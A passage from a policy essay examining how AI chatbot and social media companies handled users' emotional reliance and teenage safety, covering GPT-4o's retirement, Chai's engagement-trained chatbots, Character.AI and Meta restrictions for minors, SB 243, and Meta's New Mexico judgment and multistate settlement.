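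Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, argues that users' attachment shortens the period in which a company can easily change a model, even for safety reasons. Naito studied 150 posts from the first two days after GPT-4o's removal and found expressions of attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. The sample is small, and OpenAI did retire the model six months later, so attachment made withdrawal harder but did not prevent it. Still, the argument is a good reason to test for reliance before launch or soon after, when few people have become attached.

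Between GPT-4o's return and its retirement, OpenAI tried a partial measure. From September 2025, it could switch a sensitive conversation to another model, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. Users kept the familiar model for ordinary conversations and got a safer one where the risk was highest, but the familiar personality could disappear just as someone was confiding in it. About 8% of the posts Wu could interpret were mainly about this and similar changes to how the model behaved.

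Naito recommends a gradual rollout, a clear retirement schedule and a short period in which both models are available. Most users got none of these in the August switch. Subscribers had both models for six months after GPT-4o returned, but they learned the end date only 15 days ahead. In May 2026 OpenAI gave 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 days for o3, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. GPT-4o had the most publicly devoted users of the three models, but the shortest notice. However, if a model is harming people, a longer overlap prolongs the harm. One compromise is to close the model to new users immediately and give existing users longer.

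A company could also withdraw the model in stages, removing it from randomly chosen groups over several weeks and asking people in each group about their mood, sleep and contact with others. Those who still had the model would serve as the control group, and the company would learn whether losing it hurt people and for how long. If 40,000 of GPT-4o's roughly 800,000 daily users had answered, half of them still with the model, the survey could have detected an average change of about 0.03 standard deviations, which is smaller than the measured effect of leaving Instagram. Phang and colleagues believe that people should know about and consent to experiments on their emotional well-being. Since everyone would lose the model anyway, the company would need consent mainly for the questions, and it could let anyone who was struggling keep the model until the last group lost it.

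Lai suggests archives, optional access to old models and ways to carry parts of the relationship over to a new model. OpenAI's tone controls are a modest version of the last idea, but a company that copies what people loved about a model may also copy what made them dependent on it. OpenAI said that feedback about GPT-4o directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. GPT-5.1 Instant's emotional-reliance score then slipped, as the table above shows, but GPT-5.2 Instant did better in the simulated conversations. A company may therefore be able to restore some of the warmth without increasing dependence.

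Optional access to GPT-4o is hard to provide because the name covered a series of versions. After the retirement, developers could still use a fixed copy from November 2024 through OpenAI's programming interface. The version people had talked to in ChatGPT was a later one, available to developers as "chatgpt-4o-latest". Wu reports that OpenAI removed it on 17 February 2026 without having released a fixed copy, so even people willing to pay for developer access could no longer use it.

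## Chatbot features delayed or closed to minors

People grew attached to GPT-4o even though ChatGPT is a general assistant. Companion chatbots are designed to offer a relationship, acting as friends, partners or fictional characters. At least one developer trained its chatbots on signs that a user would keep talking. Between October 2025 and March 2026, Character.AI and Meta announced they would close such products to under-18s, and OpenAI postponed a sexual-content mode for adults.

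### How Chai trained for retention

Chai Research runs an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company used its users' behaviour to choose the chatbots' replies. The paper treats engagement and entertainment as the critical property of a social chatbot, and assumes that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it for longer and return more often.

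The team started with GPT-J, an openly available language model, and fine-tuned it on novels because training on ordinary dialogue had made it bland. They then trained a second, smaller reward model to score its replies. Hiring people to rate replies would have been slow and expensive, so the team inferred ratings from the behaviour of Chai's users. In one version, a reply counted as engaging if the user kept talking after it. In another, a reply counted as unengaging if the user pressed a button to get a different one. For each user message, the chatbot wrote four replies and showed only the one with the highest score.

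Chai compared three reward models with the same chatbot running without one. The A/B test followed new users for 30 days:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Requests for a different reply | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

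These are relative changes. If 10% of new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, the best version would have raised that to about 13%. In shorter tests, conversations grew by as much as 54% when the team also changed the underlying chatbot. The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 70%, higher than any result in its tables.

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. People seem to have come back mainly because the chatbot gave them fewer bad replies, which is a real improvement. Training on whether the conversation continues is harder to defend, because it treats every ending as a failure. A reply that persuades someone to go to bed at two in the morning gets the same label as one that bores them into leaving.

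Irvine and colleagues report no measure of loneliness, sleep or compulsive use. Chai's retention tests had at least 10,000 people in each group. By the formula used earlier for surveys, about 5,300 answers per group would be enough to detect a rise in compulsive use from 3% to 4%. Chai would have struggled to get answers from half the users in each group, but even a smaller survey could have detected a large increase.

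### Character.AI closes open-ended chat

Character.AI lets people create characters and talk to them. Its maker, Character Technologies, markets it as "AI that feels alive", according to the Australian online safety regulator eSafety. By October 2025 a growing number of families had sued the company. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* describes a 14-year-old boy in Florida who fell in love with a chatbot and spent days confiding in it and exchanging sexual fantasies. When his mother took his phone away to punish him, he became despondent. After his death, she came to see his despondency as a mixture of withdrawal and grief.

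Such cases show how intense an attachment can become, but not how many teenagers have one, or whether the chatbot caused a crisis or attracted a child who was already in trouble. Character.AI's own usage records might have helped show how many teenagers were attached. In October 2026 a coalition of state attorneys general alleged that the company had marketed the product as harmless entertainment "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The states' notice only reserves their right to object to a sale, and it is not a court finding.

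On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reported that it would limit their chat time until then, starting at two hours a day and progressively reducing it. Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s* explains that the company also planned to check ages with its own model and outside tools such as Persona. Child safety advocates praised the decision, but Bloomberg's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about whether the age checks would work.

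The falling time limit addressed the danger that the most attached users would be hurt most by losing the feature, a danger similar to the one OpenAI faced when it withdrew GPT-4o. A bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that some children might be at risk of self-harm or suicide when the ban began, and asked the state to issue a public warning. A Character.AI spokesperson told KQED that the company was closing the feature slowly and had consulted experts in teenagers' online safety. Character.AI gave users 27 days, compared with OpenAI's 15 for the final retirement of GPT-4o. This seems a reasonable compromise, since a longer phase-out would have prolonged any harm from the chats themselves.

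To replace chat for minors, Character.AI promised tools for making videos, stories and streams with its characters. The change kept the characters but removed the private, continuing conversation at the centre of the lawsuits. A teenager could still use a story-making tool compulsively, but would probably find it harder to treat the tool as a partner or confidant.

Character.AI's restriction on open-ended chat for under-18s took effect on 25 November, according to eSafety. No study appears to have been published on how the teenagers fared, how many moved to other chatbots or how many passed as adults. Character.AI could have studied the effects by surveying users a few months below and above 18 about their sleep, mood and contact with friends, before and after the change. Only the younger group lost open-ended chat, and the two groups should have been alike in most other ways. The comparison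 would have been imperfect, because some of the younger group would have slipped through the age checks and many people leave school at about 18, but the survey would have cost little.

In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle lawsuits over suicides and mental health crises, The American Bazaar reported. As a result, no jury will decide in those cases whether the chatbots caused the harm.

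Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, blaming "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). Its costs had exceeded its income long before it closed chat to teenagers. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing figures 404 Media took from the chief executive's court declaration, puts the company's computing costs at $13.8 million a month in 2024. Its revenue from all sources peaked at $5.3 million a month. Longer conversations cost a chatbot company more in computing, whereas a social media company can show another hour of other people's videos relatively cheaply.

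On 2 December the company announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction for the platform with a bid worth more than $32 million. About $24.7 million of that is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says the buyer will not receive under-18 accounts or their data. This exclusion relies on the age checks, so the account of a teenager who passed as an adult would presumably still transfer.

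The court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December. The states had already told the court that any sale must address child safety and age checks, and state regulators still object. They have good reason to want written conditions, because Character.AI closed the feature voluntarily and a new owner could reopen it unless a settlement or court order prevents it. The buyer has said it is committed to maintaining the platform's safety standards, but a term in the sale agreement would be easier to enforce.

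### Meta's pause

Meta trained its AI characters through 15 versions to raise engagement. In October 2025, after criticism of flirtatious conversations between its chatbots and minors, the company previewed controls that would let parents turn off teenagers' private chats with the characters. On 23 January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to them worldwide "in the coming weeks", according to Reuters' *Meta halts teens’ access to AI characters globally* (2026). The pause covered people with teen accounts and people who claimed to be adults but whom Meta's age-prediction system flagged as possible minors, according to Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters*.

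Fox Business' *Meta to suspend teens’ access to AI characters amid safety overhaul* links the pause to the earlier criticism. Meta's spokesperson gave a more practical reason: the company was building new characters for adults and teenagers and did not want to build the parental controls twice. Both explanations may be true. If Meta had thought the existing characters were safe for teenagers, it could have left them running until the new ones were ready, as it did for adults. Meta also required parental controls before teenagers could return, although it had first released the characters to them without those controls.

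*Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters* (Diallo, 2026) reports that the planned version for teenagers would keep to subjects such as education, sport and hobbies. Meta gave no launch date, and it is unclear whether teenagers had regained access by early December 2026. A New Mexico ruling, covered in the next section, also limits chatbots.

Teenagers could still use Meta AI, the company's general assistant, which Meta said already had age-appropriate protections. But Meta's heart-emoji experiment showed that people also use the assistant for companionship. Closing the characters to teenagers removes the product that most openly offers a relationship, although lonely teenagers can still look for one in the assistant.

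### OpenAI's adult mode

Character.AI and Meta restricted products that teenagers were already using, while OpenAI delayed a feature it had not yet launched, an "adult mode" that would allow sexual content in ChatGPT. Sam Altman announced it on X in October 2025 without first telling his staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. Fidji Simo, the former head of Facebook who was then running OpenAI's applications business, later confirmed that OpenAI planned to launch it in the first quarter of 2026. In March OpenAI postponed it for the second time and set no new date.

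In October, OpenAI appointed a council of eight experts to advise it on users' mental health and emotions. The Decoder, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the council unanimously opposed adult mode when OpenAI briefed it in January. One member warned of creating a "sexy suicide coach". Members argued that AI-generated erotica could foster unhealthy emotional dependence and that minors would find ways to access it.

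The council's concern about minors depends largely on how well OpenAI can tell who is a minor. On 20 January, the company began rolling out a system that estimates whether an account probably belongs to someone under 18 and, if so, applies extra safeguards (*Our approach to age prediction*, 2026). In testing, the system classified about 12% of minors as adults. At that rate, about 12 million of the roughly 100 million under-18s who use ChatGPT each week could get past the check, though many of them would never look for erotica.

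OpenAI could let fewer minors through by demanding stronger evidence that someone is an adult, but it would then misjudge more adults. Suppose, with invented error rates for adults, that ChatGPT has 100 million users under 18 and 700 million over:

| Setting | Minors classed as adults | Adults classed as minors |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient: misses 12% of minors, misjudges 2% of adults | 12 million | 14 million |
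| Strict: misses 4% of minors, misjudges 10% of adults | 4 million | 70 million |

TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports complaints from adults who were wrongly given the teenage restrictions and thought that proving their age would invade their privacy. Such errors are a serious problem when the restrictions affect all of ChatGPT, but they matter much less for an optional sexual feature, because an adult who refuses to show identification loses only that feature. OpenAI could therefore use a much stricter age check for adult mode than for the rest of the product.

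Even a perfectly accurate age check would not address the council's other objection, because adults can become dependent on a chatbot too. OpenAI's emotional-reliance tests would not show how using an erotic companion every night for six months affects people.

OpenAI publicly attributed the March delay to "work that is a higher priority for more users right now". It did not credit the council, and it had continued with the plan for weeks after the January meeting. Published accounts do not establish whether the council's objections influenced the decision. They also do not mention any maximum error rate or finding about dependence that would decide whether adult mode can launch. OpenAI's last clear public position, from March, was that it had postponed adult mode indefinitely but still intended to release it. It is unclear whether that is still the plan in December 2026.

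### California's SB 243

California's law on companion chatbots, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, along with some video-game characters and voice assistants. The law probably covers ChatGPT, since people use it for much more than work.

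The law includes one release gate. An operator may not let a companion chatbot engage with users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The operator must also publish details of the protocol, but does not have to show before launch that it works. From July 2027, the operator must report each year how many crisis referrals it made, though a rise could mean either more users in distress or better detection.

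For users it knows to be minors, an operator must also:

- tell them they are talking to an AI
- remind them at least every three hours of continuing use to take a break
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot producing sexually explicit images or directly telling them to engage in sexual conduct

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

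These duties are modest compared with what the companies did voluntarily. Character.AI's temporary limit would have ended a teenager's chats for the day an hour before the first mandatory reminder. TikTok executives had already found that videos urging people to take a break did little. The law's protections for minors may also not apply to those who get past the age check, because the company must know that a user is a minor. It probably doesn't know this about a 15-year-old whom OpenAI's system has classed as an adult.

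An earlier draft of the law would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates", according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The requirement would have protected users of all ages. The trade groups TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed the bill, and the final law does not include this requirement.

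The draft would have directly targeted training like Chai's, but it would have been hard to apply because almost any improvement to a chatbot, including removing bad replies, makes people use it more. A narrower rule might have barred operators from training a chatbot to prolong conversations or having it plead with people who are trying to leave.

### The FTC's questions about testing

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has asked companies about the testing that SB 243 does not require. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information, including how they make money from engagement, approve characters, and "measure, test, and monitor for negative impacts before and after deployment" (FTC, 2025).

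The FTC's orders require companies to describe their testing protocols and red-team exercises, and to supply monthly figures on how often and how long people chat, broken down by age group, according to PPC Land. The FTC could then compare companies' claims about protecting minors with the hours minors spend chatting. It could also see whether a company had looked for harm before launch or only after complaints.

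This is a study, not an enforcement case. The FTC used a power that lets it demand information without a specific law-enforcement purpose, so the orders do not require anyone to delay a launch or pass a test. The agency does not appear to have published findings by early December 2026. It has since opened a separate investigation into the safety of AI systems (ABC News, *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026).

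### Restricting by age or changing the product for everyone

The main advantage of an age restriction is that a company can impose it within weeks, without first working out which part of a feature does the harm. It also leaves adults free to choose products that others might think bad for them, and fits the widely shared view that children need more protection than adults.

The restriction does not protect vulnerable adults, however, and teenagers get the unchanged product when they turn 18. Most of the people affected may be adults, because most users are adults. In an invented example, a chatbot has 10 million users under 18 and 90 million adult users, and 2% of the minors and 1% of the adults develop emotional reliance, which is 200,000 minors and 900,000 adults. The table compares an age restriction that misses 12% of minors with a design change that prevents a fifth of cases at every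 age.

| | Cases prevented among minors | Cases prevented among adults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age restriction | 176,000 | 0 | 176,000 |
| Design change for everyone | 40,000 | 180,000 | 220,000 |

The design change prevents more cases overall but leaves 160,000 minors reliant on the chatbot, compared with 24,000 under the restriction. The restriction's figure is optimistic because it leaves out any excluded teenagers who become reliant on another company's chatbot.

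A design change also requires knowing what to change. OpenAI could identify sycophancy in ChatGPT's replies and reduce it for everyone, and protecting only minors from bad advice would have made little sense. Emotional reliance is less well understood. In the trial by OpenAI and MIT, a warmer voice did not clearly make people more dependent, so making a chatbot colder might annoy users without helping them.

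Chai's results suggest a better training signal. The reward model that learned only to avoid rejected replies achieved most of the gain in retention while barely lengthening conversations, so a company could train on that signal and drop the one for keeping people talking. Chai's data don't show whether this would reduce reliance, and some of the users who kept coming back may have been compulsive.

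The two approaches work best together. A company can keep a companion chatbot closed to minors while it tests such changes on adults who have agreed to answer questions about their sleep, relationships and control over their use. If the changes work, adults benefit first, but the company would still need separate evidence before readmitting teenagers, because a design that is safe for most 30-year-olds may not be safe for a 14-year-old.

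## The New Mexico ruling and Meta's settlement with the states

Character.AI and Meta closed their chatbots to teenagers voluntarily. In August 2026, two American courts ordered limits on how people under 18 use Facebook and Instagram, which Meta cannot reverse by itself. A New Mexico judge issued one order after a trial. The other put into effect a settlement worth up to $17.1 billion with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion.

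Meta had already lost two jury trials that year. In March, jurors in Los Angeles found against it in the case of the young woman who had used Instagram's cosmetic filters, and jurors in New Mexico found that it had broken the state's consumer protection law. Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat settled similar suits, according to OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026). Thousands remained, and an appeals ruling in August allowed them to proceed. That month, four states took Meta to trial in Oakland, California. The company settled less than ten days later but denied the allegations.

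### The New Mexico case

The New Mexico case had two stages. In the first, a jury considered whether Meta had misled people about the risks to children. It counted 75,000 violations, based on how many under-18s had used the platforms without being properly informed, and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, $375 million in total. In the second, in May, Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard without a jury the state's claim that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right that belongs to the whole public.

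Biedscheid agreed, and on 6 August ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund, most of it for mental health treatment. His reasons appear in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). The two sums come to $942 million. Meta made a profit of about $60 billion in 2025, and investors seemed to shrug, according to the Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). At that rate Meta earns $942 million in less than six days, so the restrictions on its products probably matter more to it than the money. (The $25 billion that Meta must pay New Mexico under an October verdict, covered in PBS News' *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (2026), comes from a separate case about Facebook users' privacy.)

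### The evidence on engagement

An internal Meta presentation from May 2020 described approval and acceptance as "huge rewards for teens", and likes, comments and notifications as reasons they keep coming back to Instagram. One chart had arrows leading from "Fewer Notifications" to "Fewer Sessions" to "Less Time Spent". The chart shows that staff expected fewer notifications to reduce use of the app, but not that anyone kept notifications for that reason. Still, a team with a target for sessions would have had little incentive to cut them.

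In August 2022 another presentation, *Late Night Use*, reported that 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed behaviours associated with problematic use, and that 7.4% used the app at hours when most people would be losing sleep. If those shares held among Instagram's roughly 195,000 monthly teenage users in New Mexico, they would represent about 36,000 and 14,000 people.

The 18.3% figure is much higher than Cheng and colleagues' 3.1% for US Facebook users, but they counted only people who reported serious harm. Meta's later figure covers people who behave in ways associated with a problem, some of whom may not have one, so it is better read as a warning sign than as a rate of addiction.

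Meta could still have used such figures as guardrail metrics. With about 1.1 million teenagers in each group, an A/B test would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 7.4% to 7.5%. Biedscheid does not describe any launch that Meta held back because of either figure.

Arvind Narayanan, who testified as an expert on algorithms, said that Meta could measure value over the long run instead of relying on "very short-term experiments, which I found was the common practice at Meta". The seven-day tests of Meta's AI characters fit this description, although the nine-year advertising experiment shows that Meta can also run long experiments.

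Other documents concerned teenagers specifically. According to a June 2023 presentation, "teen ranking is especially driven by engagement terms", and teenagers had worse experiences than adults with harmful content and behaviour. Witnesses also described an internal report from 2018 that called autoplay, endless scroll and low-value notifications "addictive-like". These documents show that staff had identified both the features and the group at greatest risk well before the trial, but they give much less evidence of how large the harm was.

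### Did Meta's platforms cause the harm?

Zachary Ward, an expert in health and decision science, analysed a 2023 survey of New Mexico pupils for the state. He estimated that one in ten people aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern they would not have had without social media. He put the share at 26% among those with symptoms of depression and 40% for disordered eating among younger pupils.

These estimates depend on comparing pupils who use social media differently. Ward adjusted only for other influences that the survey had recorded. A teenager whose parents are separating might sleep badly, feel depressed and spend more time on Instagram. If the survey didn't ask about the separation, the analysis could attribute part of the separation's effect to Instagram.

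The deactivation experiments give a rough check on the size of Ward's estimate. Suppose one teenager in five has symptoms of depression and mood follows a normal distribution. Everyone's mood would have to improve by about 0.2 standard deviations for 26% of those cases to disappear. Leaving Facebook for six weeks improved emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations, which would remove about 8% of cases. Both results could be right, because the experiments tested adults leaving one app for a few weeks, while Ward estimated the effect of all social media over years of adolescence. But the experiments do not confirm an effect as large as Ward's.

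Meta's experts argued that studies do not definitively establish that social media causes mental health problems. Biedscheid thought their analysis too restrictive and preferred to consider the evidence as a whole, including long-term studies, experiments, internal documents, and testimony from doctors and teachers. Kimothi Cain, a child psychiatrist, said social media played a significant role in the conditions of about 30% of the children her clinic treated.

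The legal question was also easier to answer than the scientific one, because the state had to prove only that Meta had contributed substantially to the crisis, not how much of it Meta had caused. Biedscheid compared the case with one in California, in which a court held several makers of lead paint responsible for the same nuisance. He added that even without estimates like Ward's, more anxiety, depression and lost sleep were the "highly probable result" of Meta's methods for raising engagement. That inference is reasonable for sleep, since Meta had measured late-night use directly, but less secure for depression, since the experiments found small average effects.

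Meta also pointed out that teenagers use other platforms more. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 73% of US teenagers used YouTube daily and 57% used TikTok, compared with 50% for Instagram and 20% for Facebook. Biedscheid accepted this and reduced the fund to reflect Meta's market share. But school staff had told him that Instagram caused more trouble than other apps, partly because it involves pupils' relationships with one another. Videos from strangers can keep children awake, but they are less likely to cause fights at school.

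### The factory and its pollution

Meta's lawyers argued that a court may order a factory that pollutes the air to stop polluting and repair the damage, but should not close the factory or interfere with what it makes. Judge Biedscheid adopted this reasoning, and it shaped his order. He compared the platforms to the factory, posts and advertisements to its products, and psychological harm and sexual exploitation to the pollution.

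He also recognised that people want what Meta provides. Social media helps people keep in touch with friends and family, and can give members of marginalised groups a community they lack nearby. It also carries news and educational material and helps small businesses find customers. He therefore wanted to reduce the harm without making Facebook and Instagram unworkable or uncompetitive.

For five years, Meta must do the following for users under 18 in New Mexico:

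- stop most notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on school days
- hide like counts by default, unless a parent agrees to show them
- limit use to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram

Biedscheid took many of these measures from Meta's own proposals. The notification rule addresses the first step in the 2020 chart, though messages from people the teenager is connected to can still arrive at night. The monthly limit averages three hours a day. It should affect the heaviest users, since the top 1% of New Mexico's teenage Facebook users spent at least 290 minutes a day there, or about 145 hours a month. The limit doesn't specifically address late-night use, and someone could spend ten hours a day on Instagram for nine days before reaching it.

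The order also covers AI chatbots. Meta must prevent them from having romantic or sexualised conversations with minors, or simulating such interactions with a minor for adult users. Biedscheid noted that Meta had spent much of the trial explaining how teenagers got round its safety tools, yet expressed "exasperated surprise" that people were not using its chatbots as intended. He thought Meta should have expected this misuse.

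### Why the ranking algorithm escaped

Biedscheid found that autoplay, infinite scroll, like counts and algorithmic recommendations together encourage compulsive use among teenagers. Of these four features, he restricted only like counts. He also restricted notifications, but he ordered no change to the design of Meta's algorithms.

The judge gave two main reasons. First, autoplay, infinite scroll and recommendations control how people see posts, so an order to change them might conflict with the First Amendment, which protects free speech. It might also conflict with Section 230, a federal law that generally shields platforms from liability for what their users post. He had allowed the state's claim to proceed despite Section 230 because the claim concerned design, but he thought the law still limited what he could order. Second, he had power only over Meta, and its rivals use these features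 too. Restrictions on one company could harm its business and send teenagers to its competitors.

The concern about rivals does not distinguish between the features very well, because other platforms also send notifications and count likes. The distinction therefore depends mostly on how close each feature is to content. A notification can arrive when nobody is using the app, whereas an order about ranking would change which posts people see.

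The state had also asked for changes to the algorithm that Biedscheid found "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable". He rejected a child safety monitor for a similar reason. He wrote that a pollution inspector measures a known pollutant against a fixed limit, while the state's monitor would have chosen the pollutants, set the limits and perhaps told the factory to make something else. This criticism is fair, but Meta's presentation on late-night use shows that at least one relevant problem was measurable. The state could have asked Meta to report that 7.4% figure every six months without telling it how to rank a single post.

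Biedscheid relied heavily on informing users. Meta must show teenagers a weekly banner linking to safety material. For their first 30 days, new users must also see daily screens about risks and tools, including how to reset recommendations after falling into a rabbit hole. TikTok's experience with its screen-time dashboard and break videos gives little reason to expect much from these measures.

The order contains two release gates. During the five years, Meta may not withdraw or weaken the required protections for adolescents without the state's written agreement or the court's permission. A backtest that left some New Mexico teenagers without one of those protections would presumably need the same approval. The second gate requires Meta, before changing its system for reporting suspected child abuse material, to consult the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which receives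 the reports, and to test that the change works as intended. Meta can change the ranking of a teenager's feed without either step.

### The settlement with the states

A settlement can include terms that a court might hesitate to impose, because the company has agreed to them. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed the states' consent judgment, a settlement with the force of a court order, on 26 August. Meta has six months from that date to make the product changes, so evidence of their effects is unlikely before 2027.

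| For users under 18 | New Mexico judgment | States' consent judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 90 hours a month | Two hours a day by default; a parent can remove it |
| Night | Most notifications off, 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. | Access blocked by default, midnight to 6 a.m. |
| Like counts | Hidden by default | Hidden by default |
| Feed ranking | No change | Option of a non-personalised, chronological feed |
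| Outside checks | No monitor; Meta files reports with the court | Independent auditor for five years |
| Length | Five years | Ten years for most terms |

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, considers the settlement weaker than the state's judgment, according to Fortune (2026). The settlement's time limit is weaker if a parent removes it, but otherwise its two hours a day is stricter than the judgment's 90 hours a month. The settlement's night rule is also stronger, because it closes most of the app instead of only silencing it. Meta says teenagers will be unable to post or view their feed, Stories or Reels during those hours, and that the daily limit will count time across several accounts if the company detects that they belong to one person.

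These defaults are much stronger than TikTok's 60-minute limit, which teenagers could override themselves. Parents who find Meta's limit annoying may still turn it off, and Meta has not yet published figures on how many will. If most parents of heavy users did, the average time spent might hardly change.

The chronological feed is likely to do less because teenagers have to choose it. If 3.48% of them chose it, as with Instagram's controls for like counts, and each used the app 10% less, as in the 2020 test of a similar feed, average use would fall by about 0.35%. Some might benefit a lot, but the option leaves the ranked feed as it is for everyone else.

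Meta must also hide like counts by default, a change it had tested in Project Daisy, and bar certain cosmetic-surgery filters. "Productive pause" prompts will encourage people to take a break during long sessions. Jennifer King, a privacy and data policy fellow at Stanford University, noted that the settlement does not address infinite scroll.

### Tests of the protections themselves

The consent judgment is meant to prevent Meta from gradually weakening the features it has promised. If Meta changes a feature, the new version must be at least as effective as the old one. Meta may run "reasonable, limited duration tests", and the auditor reviews how long they last.

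This addresses part of what went wrong in TikTok's backtest, since an auditor could object to a test that lasted up to a year. But the risk also depends on how many users are in the test. A one-week test on half of Meta's teenage users could leave more teenagers without a protection than a three-month test on 1% of them. The purpose of the test matters too, as it did at TikTok.

"At least as effective" needs a measure and a margin. For the daily limit, Meta could count how many teenagers stay within two hours. A redesigned warning might do equally well on that count but annoy more families into switching the limit off, making it less effective overall, so Meta would also have to count the families who switch it off.

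A non-inferiority test checks that a new version is not worse than the old one by more than a chosen margin, so whoever chooses the margin decides how much worse the new version may be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of teenagers get round the present limit, and Meta wants to show that a redesign would raise this to no more than 11%. If the redesign works as well as the present limit, a test with about 11,000 teenagers in each group would have an 80% chance of showing this, with a 5% risk of approving a redesign that raised the rate to 11%. With a margin of 0.1 percentage points, the test would need about 1.1 million in each group. Among 10 million teenagers, the one-point margin could let another 100,000 get round the limit, and several redesigns in a row could add many more.

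A very short test could make the redesign look better than it is, because teenagers may take weeks to learn to avoid a new version of a limit. The auditor could use its access to Meta's data to check for this by continuing to compare the results after Meta releases the redesign to everyone.

These terms cover changes to the protections. If Meta changed its ranking formula so that the feed was harder to leave, but kept the two-hour limit and the other features, the requirement would probably not apply. The limit would curb some of the extra use, but a teenager who used to spend 40 minutes a day on Instagram could reach two hours before it had any effect.

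### What the auditor can do

According to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), Meta and a bipartisan committee of up to six attorneys general's offices must agree on the auditor. The auditor can examine raw data, internal documents and systems, speak to staff, and take concerns directly to the committee. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must prepare a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding.

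This is much more than outside researchers usually get, and it would let the auditor check a claim about effectiveness instead of accepting Meta's summary. But the states must apparently keep the audit reports confidential. Jeff Allen, chief research officer of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit of people who have worked on platform safety, welcomed independent checks but objected that parents will probably not see the data. Without it, parents could not judge, for example, how often Instagram puts children in contact with dangerous adults.

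New Mexico has the reverse arrangement. Meta must file a report with the court every June and December, but it writes the report itself and no monitor checks it. The order pauses the five-year period during an appeal if Meta posts a bond, so an appeal could delay the reports. Some confidentiality makes sense for methods that predators could evade, but there is less reason for it with the number of teenagers who exceed two hours or use Instagram after midnight. The states could publish those figures without revealing how Meta detects anyone.

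Arturo Béjar, a former Meta safety leader who testified in the Oakland trial, wants "effectiveness obligations", a duty to reduce the harm young people experience and to have somebody independent measure it. He objects that a company can install every required feature and change very little. TikTok's 60-minute limit, for example, barely reduced average use.

An effectiveness obligation would be harder to write than a list of features. Meta does not control everything that affects a teenager's mood, and reported harm might rise because of a pandemic or a better survey. The states could avoid much of this problem by measuring outcomes closer to the product, such as unwanted sexual messages or use during sleeping hours, and by comparing randomly chosen groups. PBS News' *With time limits and stronger age checks, Meta's new rules for kids* reported that Béjar also testified that Meta had "no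 goals, no metrics" for checking suspected under-13s. If he is right, the company did not measure that problem the way it measures growth.

### The cost to privacy and speech

All these protections depend on knowing who is under 18. Within a year, Meta must be able to distinguish children under 13, teenagers and adults to specified standards of accuracy. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objects that this will require more personal information from users of every age. EFF (2026) also warns of data breaches and government demands for the data, and says the settlement's privacy rules do not stop states from using information collected under the settlement for other law enforcement purposes.

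The foundation also complains that young people will be less able to speak, find information and form communities. New Mexico's judge heard evidence of these benefits. They may matter most to a teenager who is isolated at home, who may also be least able to ask a parent for more time. A two-hour limit leaves room for much conversation, so the complaint seems a stronger argument for exceptions than for having no limit. The privacy objection is harder to answer, because a better age check usually requires more information about everyone, including adults whom the limits do not cover.

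Biedscheid faced the same difficulty and ordered less. A federal privacy law restricts the data companies may collect from children under 13, and he thought it prevented him from requiring some age checks. He accepted Meta's plan for improving its age estimates, although he called it "far from ideal or sufficient", and left stronger measures to lawmakers.

### Terms that depend on rivals

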